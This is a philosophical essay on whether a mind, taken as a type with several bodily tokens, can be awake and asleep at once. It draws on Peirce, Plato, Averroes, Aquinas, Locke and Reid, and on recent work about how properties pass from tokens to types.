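# One mind with many copies, and whether it can be awake and asleep at once

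## Types, tokens and the puzzle of the mind that is awake and asleep

People ordinarily think of a person as a single thing that can travel, grow old and fall asleep, but cannot be in two places at once. Some philosophers instead hold that a person, or a person's mind, is a repeatable thing, related to a living body roughly as the novel *Moby-Dick* is related to a printed copy of it. The novel has many copies but is still one novel. If a mind is like that, one mind could have several bodies at once.

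Ideas similar to that of one mind with many copies appear in medieval disputes over whether all human beings share a single intellect, and in recent debates about copying a mind into a computer. Unlike a novel, which can also have many copies, a mind can be awake or asleep. If one of its bodies is awake while another is asleep, it is unclear whether the mind is awake, asleep, both or neither.

### One word, twenty times on a page

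The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced the vocabulary for this debate in 1906. He observed that when people measure a manuscript by counting its words, the occurrences of "the" on a page of English, usually about twenty, count as twenty words. In another sense, English has only one word "the", however often people write it. Peirce called the one word a type and each of the twenty marks a token, or instance, of that type. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note to a daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note has two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens.

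Tokens of a word are easy to find, since they are ink on paper or sounds in a room. But Peirce thought the type, the one word "the", could not lie visibly on a page, and he wrote that it does not exist. Liebesman explains that Peirce used "exist" only for things that react with their surroundings, and that he still called types real.

Philosophers now usually put the contrast in terms of the concrete and the abstract. Concrete things, such as stones, paintings and animals, have a location and can affect other things. Abstract things, on the standard description in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects*, lack a location in space, causal power, or both. Numbers are the standard example. Words and songs fit the description less neatly because they seem to have histories. "The" seems not to have existed before Middle English, nor "Hey Jude" before it was composed, and "doubt"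 used to be spelled "dout". Some philosophers answer that abstract things can have histories. Others, including Ben Caplan and Carl Matheson, hold that a musical work is a material thing whose parts are its performances, and so is not a type.

One reason to believe in types is that some truths do not seem to be about any token. Printers have produced *War and Peace* thousands of times, though they printed each copy only once. Something similar holds for states of mind. Pain is common after surgery, but this is not a fact about any single episode of pain.

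On the usual account, pain is therefore a type too, and the ache in one patient's knee is a token of it. This doesn't change the number of persons, since two patients in pain are still two patients. The claim that a person is a type goes much further. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson separates the idea that being a person consists in having a certain pattern from the idea that the person literally is the pattern. Two bodies could be tokens of one person only if the person is the pattern. A type in this sense is also different from a *kind* of person, such as an introvert. Ordinary English can mislead here because "type of" usually means "kind of". As Liebesman points out, "Hey Jude" is a song, but nobody would call it a type of song.

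### Tokens in two places, and one thing in two places

A type can have tokens in two cities without itself being in two cities. Having several tokens at once is called multiple instantiation, while being wholly present in several places at once is called multiple location. Philosophers who study multiple location define a multiply located thing as one with more than one exact location, which is a region with exactly the same size, shape and position as the thing.

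The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Location and Mereology* (2013) gives the example of what appear to be two separate discs. They could be the two halves of one scattered object, whose only exact location is the divided region they fill together. Or they could be one disc present in two places. The object would then be disc-shaped in each place, and the divided region would not be an exact location of it. The two arrangements would look the same.

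Some supposed cases of multiple location don't involve types. A time traveller who stands beside a younger self would be one person in two places, not a type with two tokens. Whether a type is located where its tokens are depends on one's view of universals, the properties and patterns that different things can share. Some philosophers hold that a universal is wholly present in each thing that has it, which makes it multiply located. Another option is to give it a single scattered location, made up of all the places where its instances are. David Armstrong preferred to say that universals have no exact location, although they are constituents of things that do. A mind with tokens in Leeds and Lima might therefore be in both cities, spread across the two, or in neither. The puzzle about waking and sleeping arises on all of these views, because it only requires the tokens to be in two places.

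### Branching

Treating persons as types is appealing partly because of a problem about survival. In what enthusiasts call uploading, a machine would read the information in a brain and use it to produce a person in a computer, with the memories and character of the original. Enthusiasts expect that person to *be* the original. Olson observes that if the machine could do this once, it could do it twice, by sending the same information to two separate computers. This is called branching, and each of the two resulting people would have an equal claim to be the original.

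The two people in the computers cannot both be the original person. Call the original x and the other two y and z. If x = y and x = z, then y = z, but y and z are two people. There is also no reason to identify x with y rather than z, and it is hard to see how the procedure could transfer a person to a computer when performed once if it fails to do so when performed twice.

The most common repair is to add the condition that a person survives only if no branching occurs. Olson finds this arbitrary. The second copying has no causal effect on the first, so there seems to be no reason it should end a life that the first would otherwise have preserved.

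If a person is a type, neither y nor z is identical with the original person. Each is a token of that person, and two tokens of the same type need not be identical with each other, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* are separate volumes. Olson rejects this view but grants that it would solve the branching problem. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) defends a similar position, on which uploading preserves a person's type identity but not token identity. He adds that if an individual can be uploaded once, it seems that the same individual could occupy billions of robot bodies.

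The type view thus avoids making one thing identical with two, but it does not settle how to describe the one person when the bodies are in different states.

### A mind in Leeds and Lima

Some copying process has left a mind, M, with two tokens, the living human beings A and B. At noon on a December day, A is doing the accounts in Leeds. B is still asleep in Lima, where it is seven in the morning. Four claims about this case look reasonable.

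1. M is one mind, and A and B are both tokens of it.
2. M is awake if a token of it is awake, and asleep if a token of it is asleep.
3. A is awake and B is asleep.
4. Nothing is awake and asleep at once.

They cannot all be true:

- (a) A is a token of M, by claim 1.
- (b) A is awake, by claim 3.
- (c) So M is awake, by (a), (b) and the first half of claim 2.
- (d) B is a token of M, by claim 1.
- (e) B is asleep, by claim 3.
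- (f) So M is asleep, by (d), (e) and the second half of claim 2.
- (g) So M is awake and asleep at once, by (c) and (f), since everything here concerns the same moment.
- (h) M is not awake and asleep at once, by claim 4.

Lines (g) and (h) contradict each other, but any three of the claims are consistent. For instance, claims 1, 2 and 4 could all be true if B were also awake. Rejecting one claim is therefore enough to remove the contradiction, and the positions available to a philosopher differ in which claim is rejected.

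A blunt way to reject claim 1 is to say that minds are not types, and that A and B are two people with a common past. A subtler way is to say that M was one mind while its tokens were alike, and stopped being one when A got up and B stayed asleep. This second version needs an account of how much tokens of the same type can differ. Tokens of a word, at least, can differ somewhat. Liebesman argues that a child who spells "color" with a "k" has misspelled that very word, so the inscription is still a token of it. "Tire" and "tyre" are both acceptable spellings of a single word.

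Claim 2 combines two rules, and someone might drop only one. Dropping the rule about sleep leaves M awake, and dropping the rule about waking leaves it asleep. Dropping both leaves M's condition undetermined until another rule replaces them. One candidate would make M awake only when every token is awake and asleep only when every token is asleep, so M would be neither at noon in Leeds. The general question of which properties pass from copies to the thing copied also arises for novels.

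Claim 3 looks like plain observation, and denying it takes some theory. Olson argues that if a person is a pattern, then neither of the physical objects with that pattern is a person, and no material thing has any mental property. Strictly speaking, A would not be awake, even though A's eyes are open and the accounts are getting done. If anyone is awake, it is M. A philosopher who holds this view still has to say what condition M is in when one body's eyes are open in Leeds and the other's are closed in Lima.

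The remaining option is to reject claim 4 and accept that M is both awake and asleep at noon. This need not violate logic. Aristotle's law of non-contradiction, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), is that the same thing cannot both hold and not hold of the same subject at the same time and "in the same respect". Perhaps being awake in Leeds and being asleep in Lima involve different respects. Anything wholly present in two places faces a similar difficulty if its properties in one are incompatible with its properties in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of multiple location usually borrow their replies from the older debate about change, which concerns cases such as a poker that is straight at one time and bent at another.

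### Why "neither" is a possible answer

Claim 4 excludes "both" but allows "neither", because awake and asleep are contraries, which cannot both be true of a thing at the same time but can both be false of it. A dog cannot be both black and white all over, for example, and many dogs are neither. With contradictories, such as "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting", exactly one is true. This follows from two laws that hold for any statement P. By the law of non-contradiction, P and not-P are not both true, or ¬(P ∧ ¬P), and by the law of excluded middle, at least one of them is true, or P ∨ ¬P. Contraries can both be false because only non-contradiction applies to them.

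A stone is neither awake nor asleep. In *On Sleep and Sleeplessness*, Aristotle says the same of plants. He holds that being awake consists in exercising sense-perception and that sleep is a kind of tie on that power, so a living thing without the power can do neither. Every animal, however, must in his view be either awake or asleep. This may be why "neither" sounds so strange as an answer about a mind, since people apply the two words almost entirely to creatures that must be one or the other.

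The same is true of "sick" and "well" in another of Aristotle's examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. While Socrates exists, either "Socrates is sick" or "Socrates is well" is true. If there is no Socrates, both are false, and "Socrates is not sick" is true. A pair of terms can cover every subject in a certain range even though neither applies to anything outside it. If M is a type, it might be outside the range. In that case A is awake, B is asleep, and M, like the stone, is neither. This rejects both halves of claim 2, and it means "M is not awake" can be true even if M is not asleep.

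A similar puzzle arises for thinking. A is thinking about the accounts, and B, in a dreamless sleep, is not thinking at all. "M is thinking" and "M is not thinking" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true, and we cannot answer "neither". Someone who says that M is neither awake nor asleep, because types are not the sort of thing that wakes or sleeps, can say for the same reason that M is not thinking, just as stones and the number seven are not thinking. But M is supposed to be a mind, and on this answer it is not thinking even while A adds up a column of figures.

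We can also answer "M is thinking" if the rules for passing properties up from tokens are asymmetric. The rule "M is thinking if a token of it is thinking" has some appeal. The rule "M is not thinking if a token of it is not thinking" has much less, for the same reason that a person with one hand at rest may still be moving. If we accept only the first rule, M is thinking and there is no contradiction. It is less clear whether sleep should be treated like not thinking. Aristotle calls sleep a privation of waking, which makes it look like a lack, but he also holds that only a creature with the organ of sense-perception can be asleep.

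## One mind in several bodies before 1800

Peirce's vocabulary is little more than a century old, but the question of how one thing can be in many goes back to antiquity. In Plato's *Parmenides*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC, a young Socrates defends the theory of Forms. The Form of largeness, for example, is a single thing that all large things share in, and it makes them large. Forms are an ancestor of the modern concept of universals. The older philosopher Parmenides asks whether each large thing gets the whole Form or only a part.

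### A day and a sail

Parmenides objects that if each thing gets the whole Form, the Form will be complete in many separate things at once and so will be separate from itself. Socrates answers that it might be like a day, which is in many places at once and is still one day. Parmenides instead compares the Form to a sail spread over a crowd, which covers everybody, though each person has only a part of it overhead. Socrates says that perhaps this is what he meant, and he loses the argument because Forms would then have parts. A large thing would be large because of a piece of largeness that is smaller than largeness itself, and two sticks would be equal because of a portion of equality that is less than equality. Socrates finally admits that he finds the question very hard.

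He need not have accepted the sail. Nobody in Athens gets only the western end of Tuesday.

The two comparisons give different results for M, the mind with one body (A) doing accounts in Leeds and another (B) asleep in Lima. If M is like a sail, part of it is awake and part is asleep, which is no more contradictory than a sail being wet at one end and dry at the other. But this raises a problem similar to the one Parmenides pointed out, because A would have only part of a mind, although A seems to have a complete one and manages the accounts without any help from Lima. If M is like a day, A and B each have all of it, so the whole of M is both awake and asleep, which is a contradiction. A single day can admittedly be wet in Athens and fine in Megara, but we are used to describing the weather place by place and do not normally describe a person's waking that way.

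### One intellect for everybody

In the twelfth century the Andalusian philosopher Averroes, a commentator on Aristotle, proposed that human beings share part of their minds. Aristotle had written of a "possible" intellect, the power that grasps general concepts, as opposed to seeing or imagining particular things. Averroes took this intellect to be a substance separate from every human body, and held that the whole human race shares just one. Thomas Aquinas attacked the doctrine in *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas* in 1270, during a dispute in Paris with Siger of Brabant and others.

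Aquinas sets out several serious arguments for the doctrine in an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether the intellectual principle is multiplied according to the number of bodies?* One starts from the view that things of the same kind are distinct only because they are made of different matter. Two statues from one mould, for example, are distinct because each is made from a separate lump of bronze. An intellect contains no matter, so nothing seems to make one person's intellect distinct from another's. A second argument is that concepts are general. If the concept of a stone were one individual thing in my intellect and another in yours, it would seem to lose its generality.

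Aquinas replies to the first argument that a human soul, though immaterial, is the form of a particular body, meaning what makes it a living human body, so there are as many souls as bodies. He replies to the second that sharing one intellect would not help, because it would still be an individual intellect.

This last point separates the Averroist doctrine from the comparison with a novel. Human beings share one intellect much as many readers share one copy of a book. They are not tokens of it, as copies are tokens of a novel. Aquinas makes a similar distinction when he considers the idea that a human being simply is an intellect. If that were true and there were only one intellect, all human beings would be a single individual, not just members of one species.

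### Who is doing the thinking

Aquinas starts from the claim that "this singular man understands", which he thinks no one can deny. People would never ask about the intellect if they did not understand things themselves. But if a separate intellect does all the understanding, an Averroist has to explain how its activity is also Socrates's, and why Socrates understands what an elephant is while his neighbour does not.

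Averroists answered both problems by saying that people differ in their sense images, which medieval writers called phantasms. Perception leaves these images in each person's imagination. The concept of an elephant exists in the shared intellect and also, in a way, in individuals' images of elephants. Socrates has seen an elephant, so his images connect him to the intellect, and when it understands elephants, he does too. His neighbour has no such images and so lacks the connection.

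Aquinas replies that when an animal looks at a coloured wall, the colour is present in the animal's sight, but this does not make the wall see. Likewise, if Socrates only supplies images to an intellect outside him, the intellect understands his images and Socrates understands nothing. Aquinas adds that the intellect has the concept only after abstracting it from the images, which looks more like a separation from them than a connection.

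In the case of M, the difficulty was whether a property of the copies also belongs to the one mind. Averroes needs a property of the one mind to belong to the many human beings, and the wall example gives good reason to doubt that a connection between them is enough. An Averroist can fairly easily avoid outright contradiction by saying that the neighbour's failure to understand is a fact about the neighbour and does not affect the intellect's understanding. But if that understanding does not belong to Socrates either, the doctrine keeps the one mind consistent by denying that human beings have thoughts of their own.

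Aquinas also argues that a pupil could not learn from a teacher if they shared an intellect that retains its knowledge. The teacher must already know what the pupil is to learn, so the intellect would have that knowledge before the lesson started. He also thinks that a separate intellect would understand all the time, whereas ours sometimes understands and sometimes does not. On his reasoning, the shared mind would never sleep, even when the people connected to it did.

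### Counting thinkers and thoughts

In the *Summa*, Aquinas asks how many thinkers and how many acts of thinking there would be. If one man touches several things with his two hands, there is one toucher but two contacts. If many men haul a ship with one rope, there are many haulers but one pull. A smith with one hammer is one striker making one stroke. The number of agents therefore depends on how many things direct the action, not on how many tools they use.

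Aquinas argues that if Socrates and Plato shared an intellect, they would be one thinker. He holds that the intellect is in charge of everything else in a human being, including the senses, so the two men would be related to it as two hands are to one man. Two men who shared an eye, by contrast, would be two seers with one sight, because the eye serves something else in each of them. Since Aquinas also believes that understanding uses no bodily organ, he concludes that Socrates and Plato would have only one act of understanding whenever they both thought of the same thing, such as what a stone is.

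An Averroist can again appeal to sense images, since my image of a stone is not yours. Aquinas answers that one person may have many different images of stones, but the intellect abstracts a single concept from all of them and understands it in a single act. It should make no difference if the images belong to two people instead of one.

This part of the argument applies only to people thinking of the same thing. If Socrates is thinking about stones and Plato about horses, the shared intellect has two thoughts, which is not a contradiction. Choices are a harder problem for the Averroist. Aquinas argues that one intellect would mean one will, so everyone would make the same choices, which is plainly false. It would also destroy morality, since no individual would control what he did.

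This argument depends on the premise that the intellect is the ruling part of a person. Aquinas allows that if each man had something higher than the eye that used it, many men could see with one eye. An Averroist who could find something in each person that uses the intellect in the same way could say that there are many thinkers with one intellect.

### Locke's sleepers

Aquinas mocked the idea that Socrates and Plato might differ only as a man in a tunic differs from a man in a cloak. Four centuries later, the English philosopher John Locke used almost the same comparison and saw nothing absurd in it.

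Locke first discusses a mind with two bodies in *Of Ideas in general, and their Original* (1690), while arguing against the followers of Descartes, who held that the soul is always thinking, even in dreamless sleep. He reasons that if Castor's soul thinks while Castor sleeps and Castor knows nothing about it, it does not matter where the soul does its thinking. It could think in the body of Pollux, who is asleep and has no soul of his own. The two men then share one soul and "sleep and wake by turns". The soul thinks in whichever man is awake, and the sleeper is never aware of it. Locke asks whether Castor and Pollux would be two persons, as distinct as Castor and Hercules, and clearly expects the answer yes. He adds that one of them might be very happy and the other miserable.

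Locke says the same of a single body in a later chapter of *An essay concerning human understanding*. If Socrates awake and Socrates asleep do not share a consciousness, they are not the same person. Punishing the waking Socrates for what the sleeping one thought would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. The hymn writer Isaac Watts replied that Socrates is one person throughout, because the same soul and body are at work in his dreams and in his waking thoughts.

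Locke then describes two cases. In the first, two consciousnesses with no access to each other use the same body, one by day and the other by night. Locke thinks the day-man and the night-man are two persons. In the second, one consciousness acts "by intervals" in two bodies, and he thinks there is one person, just as a man is the same man in two sets of clothes. He holds that sameness of consciousness makes someone the same person, whatever happens to the soul or the body, so Castor and Pollux can share a soul and still be two persons.

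Castor and Pollux share a soul that is in only one of their bodies at a time. This makes their case different from the one in Leeds and Lima, although here too one body may be asleep while the other is awake. While the soul is thinking in Pollux, Castor's sleeping body has no soul in it, and so gives us no reason to call the soul asleep. The same is true of the person with two bodies. Locke's minds move back and forth, so a mind can be awake in one place at noon and in another at midnight, just as a traveller can. Locke opens his chapter on identity by saying that the same thing cannot be in different places at the same time, which may be why he made his characters take turns.

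Both bodies might instead be occupied all day. If whoever feels the pen in Leeds also feels the pillow in Lima, the bodies are like two limbs of one person. Locke counts a limb as part of a person as long as the person is conscious of what happens to it. When the body in Lima goes numb with sleep, the person is still awake, like someone with a numb arm. If whoever is awake in Leeds is not aware of anything in Lima, there are two persons, as with the day-man and the night-man. In both cases, no one person is awake and asleep at once.

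The case is difficult if two bodies, A and B, are not aware of each other but both remember the same childhood. Locke says that whatever is conscious of both present and past actions is the person to whom they all belong. By that rule, A and B are each the same person as the child, so they are the same person as each other. But they are two persons by the rule for the day-man and the night-man, because neither is aware of the other.

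Locke comes close to this case when he imagines a severed little finger. He says that if a man's consciousness went with the finger, the finger would be the person and would have to accept what the man did yesterday as its own actions. The rest of the body might live on and acquire its own consciousness, but the finger would have no concern for that body. Because Locke gives the old consciousness to the finger and a new one to the body, only the finger can claim the man's past.

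Locke worries that one thinking substance might remember, as its own, something that another had done. He cannot show that this is impossible, so he relies on God's goodness not to transfer a consciousness that brings reward or punishment with it.

### Several people with one past

The English clergyman Samuel Clarke saw that God's power made the problem worse. In 1707 and 1708 he argued in print with Anthony Collins, a freethinker and admirer of Locke, about whether matter can think. The exchange grew out of Clarke's letter to Henry Dodwell, who believed the soul dies with the body unless God intervenes.

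Collins thought that the brain does the thinking, and that memory keeps a person the same while the particles of the brain come and go. Gordon-Roth (2019) explains in *Tracing Reid's 'Brave Officer' Objection Back to Berkeley—And Beyond* that, in Collins's view, the brain revives its memories and imprints them on the new particles. Collins imagined a man who lives as a good Christian for forty years, loses every memory to an illness, and then lives a debauched life until he dies. He accepted that this man was two persons, and asked how Clarke could have one rewarded for ever and the other punished if they were the same person.

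Clarke objected that God could give Collins's memories to several bodies at once. If having those memories would make a new body at the resurrection Collins, then each of these bodies would be Collins, and they would all have to be one person, although they were plainly several. The argument about uploading one mind to two computers has the same form.

George Berkeley raised a related objection to Locke in 1732, and the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid later made a different version of it famous. In Reid's story, an old general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes the person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. Gordon-Roth argues that Berkeley was aiming at Collins, and that Berkeley's version works better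 against Collins than against Locke, because in Locke's view a person's consciousness can continue even when particular memories are lost.

Reid also raised the problem of duplication in a 1775 letter to the judge Lord Kames. He was criticising Joseph Priestley, the chemist and minister, who held that mental powers result from the brain's organisation and that a dead person lives again only if God restores that organisation. Reid asked whether an intelligent being made from the matter of his brain, centuries after his death, would be him. He also asked whether, if two or three such beings were made from it, they would all be him, and therefore one and the same being.

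Reid evidently thought this absurd. The type view can give the same answer here as it gives to branching, but earlier writers responded differently. Martin, Barresi and Giovannelli (1998), in *Fission Examples in the Eighteenth and Early Nineteenth Century Personal Identity Debate*, found that by the end of the eighteenth century writers had used such cases to suggest that identity is not what matters in survival. The discussion was then forgotten, and the idea seemed new when twentieth-century philosophers discussed duplication.

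## What is true of a novel when something is true of its copies

If the beings Reid imagined were all tokens of one person, that person would presumably have some of their properties, but it is hard to say which. One of them might be hungry while another was full. Philosophers have mostly studied such questions using novels, symphonies, words and animal species. They say a type inherits a property when it has the property because its tokens do.

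### The Red Flag and the red flags

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim discussed inheritance in *Art and Its Objects* (1968), a book about what sort of thing a work of art is. A painting seems to be a single physical object, but an opera cannot be, since it outlasts every performance. Wollheim took operas and novels to be types. He noticed that people often talk about a type as though it were an especially important token. For example, they sing of keeping the Red Flag flying, although they hoist a piece of cloth.

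Wollheim thought that types share many properties with their tokens. For example, the Red Flag is rectangular, as every red flag is. He called a property transmitted if the type has it because a token does, or the other way round. A copy of a railway timetable, for instance, is informative because the timetable is. The philosopher Linda Wetzel, summarising Wollheim in an encyclopedia entry, contrasts types with properties such as being white, which is not itself white even though everything that has it is.

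Location was an exception because Wollheim, according to Liebesman, denied that works of art have places. He would not have said that a novel was in Leeds because a copy was there. Other properties belong to the type alone, such as *War and Peace*'s having been printed thousands of times. *Types, Tokens, and Talk about Musical Works* (Dodd and Letts, 2017) gives the examples that Verdi composed *Aida* and that pianists frequently perform the *Moonlight Sonata*.

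### Correct and incorrect performances

The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff developed a stricter account in a 1975 article and in *Works and Worlds of Art* (1980). He held that species and works of art are norm-kinds, which can have both properly and improperly formed examples. *Aida* ends very quietly. If a conductor has the orchestra finish loudly, the audience has still heard a performance of *Aida*, and the opera still ends quietly. Similarly, "cats have fur" would be true even if every cat had been shaved.

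But if *Aida* is an abstract thing, it is not obvious how it can end quietly, because loudness depends on how strongly the air vibrates and an abstract thing contains no air. Wolterstorff's solution was that "ends quietly" has a different but related meaning when people apply it to the opera. It means that a performance of *Aida* must end quietly to be correct. The opera can have this property even if nobody ever performs it.

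Critics complain that Wolterstorff's view makes many ordinary predicates ambiguous. Using an ambiguous word once for two of its meanings usually produces a joke, as in "He lost his coat and his temper". But it sounds normal to say that a Bach invention has an F sharp in its seventh measure and that last night's performance did too. Dodd and Letts accept this as some evidence against Wolterstorff but do not think it settles the matter. "Bicycles exist, and so do numbers" also sounds normal, yet some philosophers believe that numbers exist in a different sense. Dodd and Letts think a subtle ambiguity may be worth accepting in a theory that explains how one work can have many performances.

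Wolterstorff's account would remove the contradiction about M, the mind whose token A is awake in Leeds while its token B is asleep in Lima. "M is awake" would mean that a token of M must be awake to be correct, and "M is asleep" would mean that it must be asleep. Both claims are false, since a correct token of M can be either awake or asleep.

### Brown bears and blond ones

Wetzel defended the existence of types in *Types and Tokens* (2009). Her nominalist opponents think sentences about types are a convenient way of talking about tokens. They might say that "the grizzly bear is ferocious" means that all grizzlies are ferocious. Wetzel replied that a type can have a property that some of its tokens lack. The grizzly bear is brown, for example, although some grizzlies are blond and others are black. She also considered translations using "most grizzlies", "normal grizzlies", "average grizzlies"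 and plain "grizzlies", and concluded that none works in general.

Tokens of a word vary even more than bears do. British speakers pronounce "extraordinary" with anything from two to six syllables, depending on how carefully they are talking, so its spoken tokens don't all have the same number of syllables, and its written tokens have no sound. Wetzel also pointed out that Old Glory, the American flag, had twenty-eight stars in 1846 and now has fifty. This is hard to restate as a claim about all American flags, or all normal ones, because a flag sewn in 1846 does not gain stars.

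Although Wetzel was mainly asking what sentences about types mean, her examples also count against simple rules of inheritance. If the grizzly bear is brown while some grizzlies are not, a type can have a property that some of its tokens lack. Considering only normal tokens does not always help either. People accept that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although fewer than one in a hundred do, an example Dodd and Letts take from the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie. Wetzel concluded that a type's properties depend on those of some of its tokens, but "in a complex way".

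### Four rules

The simple rules are still worth stating exactly, because each of them gives a definite answer about M. For a type T and a property F:

1. The "any" rule: T is F if and only if at least one token of T is F.
2. The "all" rule: T is F if and only if every token of T is F.
3. The "correct" rule: T is F if and only if every correctly formed token of T is F.
4. The "required" rule: T is F if and only if being F is part of what makes something a correctly formed token of T.

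The "required" rule is close to Wolterstorff's account. It differs from the "correct" rule because correct tokens can have something in common by accident. If every correct performance of an opera so far had taken place in winter, the "correct" rule would make it a winter opera, but the "required" rule would not. The two rules also give different results for works that nobody has performed. The "correct" rule has the form "for every x, if x is a correct token of T, then x is F", which logicians count as true when there are no correct tokens. Dodd and Letts object that if nobody had ever performed *Aida* correctly, the rule would make it true that *Aida* ends as loudly as possible.

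The "required" rule depends on something making a thing a token of T, and this may be hard to find. Wetzel argued that all tokens of a word have nothing interesting in common except being tokens of that word. In *Type Realism Reconsidered*, Irmak (2023) argues against treating words, music and fiction as types determined by underlying properties. The same problem could arise for M. If A and B are tokens of M only because of how someone produced them, and need not resemble each other in any particular way, M inherits very little by this rule.

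Negative properties cause trouble for all four rules. Liebesman and Magidor (2017), in *Copredication and Property Inheritance*, use the example of the book *Naming and Necessity*, which has some maroon copies and some orange ones. The orange copies are non-maroon, so the "any" rule makes the work both maroon and non-maroon. The other rules make it neither, which is no better, because anything that is not maroon is non-maroon. A defender of the rules therefore has to restrict them to positive properties and then decide whether sleep is one. Aristotle's description of sleep as a privation suggests it might not be.

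### The rules applied

Suppose only three copies of a thirty-chapter thriller survive. Someone in Leeds is reading one, which has a torn cover. The other two are closed and undamaged on a shelf in Lima, but the printer left the last chapter out of one. A missing chapter makes a copy incorrect, but a torn cover does not. The last row of the table is about M instead of the novel.

| Predicate | Any | All | Correct | Required | What people would say |
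|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has thirty chapters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | True |
| is exciting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the words alone make it so | True |
| is torn | Yes | No | No | No | False |
| is in Leeds | Yes | No | No | No | True, at least in a library catalogue |
| is being read | Yes | No | No | No | True |
| is awake (M) | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear |

No rule matches what people would say in every row. The "any" rule correctly makes the novel thirty chapters long, but it also makes it twenty-nine chapters long, because one copy is misprinted. Under the "all" rule, that misprint means the novel has neither length. The "correct" and "required" rules give the right number of chapters, but they imply that nobody is reading the novel, even though someone in Leeds is halfway through it.

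If a novel's only torn copy is also its only copy in Leeds and the only one being read, people would say that the novel is in Leeds and is being read, but not that it is torn. No rule based only on which copies have a property, or how many do, can account for this difference, however complicated the rule is, because the same copy has all three properties.

Liebesman and Magidor also conclude that there is no single formula for how the properties of a type, such as a novel, depend on those of its copies. They compare types with things that have parts. A table touches the wall if one of its legs does. It may be green because all of its parts are green. A person is animate even if all of their parts are inanimate. Whether the whole has a property depends on the property and the kind of thing the whole is, and they think the same is true of types.

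At noon in Leeds, the "any" rule makes M awake because of A and asleep because of B, which is the original contradiction. By the "all" rule, M is neither awake nor asleep. The "correct" rule gives the same answer as the "all" rule, since A and B are both healthy human beings and neither is an incorrect copy. Later in the day, when B has got up and A has not yet gone to bed, the "all" and "correct" rules both make M awake.

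By the "required" rule, M is not awake even then, because neither waking nor sleeping is part of what makes something a token of M. M cannot inherit such passing states. The "correct" rule has the same result if it concerns what correct tokens are like in general rather than what they are doing at the moment. A type can still inherit lasting traits. M could be a light sleeper without ever being asleep, just as "The grizzly bear hibernates" is true in July, when the bears are awake.

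The "required" rule looks less attractive when a type has only one token. Before the copying, M had a single body that woke up every morning, yet the rule implies that M was not awake then either. It also implies that nobody has ever been awake, if every person is a type that so far has only one token.

The "all" rule avoids this, since M is awake if its only token is awake. But it implies that M stops being awake when B falls asleep in Lima, even though A keeps working in Leeds and notices nothing. Olson objected similarly to the idea that a second copying could end a life that the first would have preserved.

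### Played in Vienna

Some things are true of a type because of a single token. If an orchestra in Vienna is playing a symphony, the symphony is being played in Vienna, even if the concert halls in Prague are silent. Liebesman and Magidor give the example of a bookshop where *War and Peace* is on the top shelf, which is arguably true if just one copy is there.

Liebesman and Magidor argue that "*War and Peace* is on the top shelf" is about the novel, and is not short for "some copy of *War and Peace* is on the top shelf". They point out that the name does not work this way in other sentences. "Tolstoy wrote *War and Peace*" does not mean that he wrote some copy of it, and it would still be true if every copy had burned. One can also say that *War and Peace* is on the top shelf and then add that reading it takes forever, where "it" is the novel. And one can say that the novel is on the shelf,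 "as is Ofra's blue pencil", which suggests that the novel and the pencil have the same property.

They apply the same tests to music. If a pianist practises the *Moonlight Sonata* from 1:30 to 1:45 every day for a week, it is natural to say that the sonata started at 1:30 each day. They conclude that the sonata is wholly located wherever its performances are, and so reject Wollheim's exception.

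Wetzel was more cautious about location. She held that the grizzly bear, as a type, has a range in the United States consisting of Montana, Wyoming and Idaho, but suggested that a type could have spatial properties without having a location. Stephen Kearns, who reviewed her book in 2010, doubted that this was enough, because it also sounds true that the grizzly bear is located in Montana. If that simply describes the type, the type is in Montana and is not abstract. Liebesman and Magidor can accept that the type is in Montana. They reject the assumption that a work cannot have a location just because it is not a physical object.

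A novel can inherit the locations of its copies without contradiction. No copy can be wholly in Leeds and wholly in Lima at once, but the novel can be in both cities if it has a copy in each. Two properties that exclude each other in a copy therefore need not exclude each other in the novel. But the novel should not inherit the property of not being in Leeds from its copies in Lima, because it would then be both in Leeds and not in Leeds.

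Damage to copies does not pass to the novel so easily. Liebesman and Magidor point out that we can say a single book, *War and Peace*, is on the top shelf and is 587,287 words long. It sounds wrong to add that it is worn out, even if every copy on the shelf is falling apart. So the novel in Leeds may not be torn, for a reason unrelated to the good condition of the copies in Lima.

A work can inherit some physical properties from its copies if they reliably have them. Liebesman and Magidor allow that *Quotations from Chairman Mao Tse-tung* may be red, because its copies consistently have red covers. *War and Peace* is arguably heavy because its copies usually are, even if someone once printed it in microscopic type in a tiny volume.

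### Waking and being torn

If "M is awake" is like "the symphony is being played", M is awake at noon because A is. B's sleep would be like the silence in Prague, or like a closed copy of a novel that someone is reading elsewhere. We don't call a novel closed just because a copy in Lima is closed. The comparison would justify the asymmetrical rule that one waking token makes M awake but one sleeping token does not make M asleep.

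Being awake and being asleep might instead be like being in Leeds and being in Lima, where a novel can be at the same time even though no single copy can. M would then be both awake and asleep if one of its copies, A or B, were awake and the other asleep. The claim that nothing is awake and asleep at once would be true of A and B but false of M.

However, being on a shelf, being read and being played all relate a work to places or people, whereas being torn or worn out is a condition of the copy itself. In Liebesman and Magidor's examples, a work can take its location from one copy, but it takes properties such as colour and weight only from copies that have them fairly reliably. A's being awake is a condition of A and lasts until bedtime, so on this pattern it is more like being torn than like being played in Vienna.

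This is only a pattern in how people talk about books and music, and people have no settled way of talking about minds with several bodies. Liebesman and Magidor's method starts from plainly true sentences, such as "*War and Peace* is on the top shelf", and works out what they are about. It can't start from "M is awake", because whether that sentence is true is in dispute.

Comparing M to a state of mind instead of a novel gives little support for M's being awake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Types and Tokens* suggests that types of mental state, such as pain, differ from words and artworks because it is more plausible that they are eternal and could not have been different in themselves. If M were a type of that sort, it could hardly change from asleep to awake.

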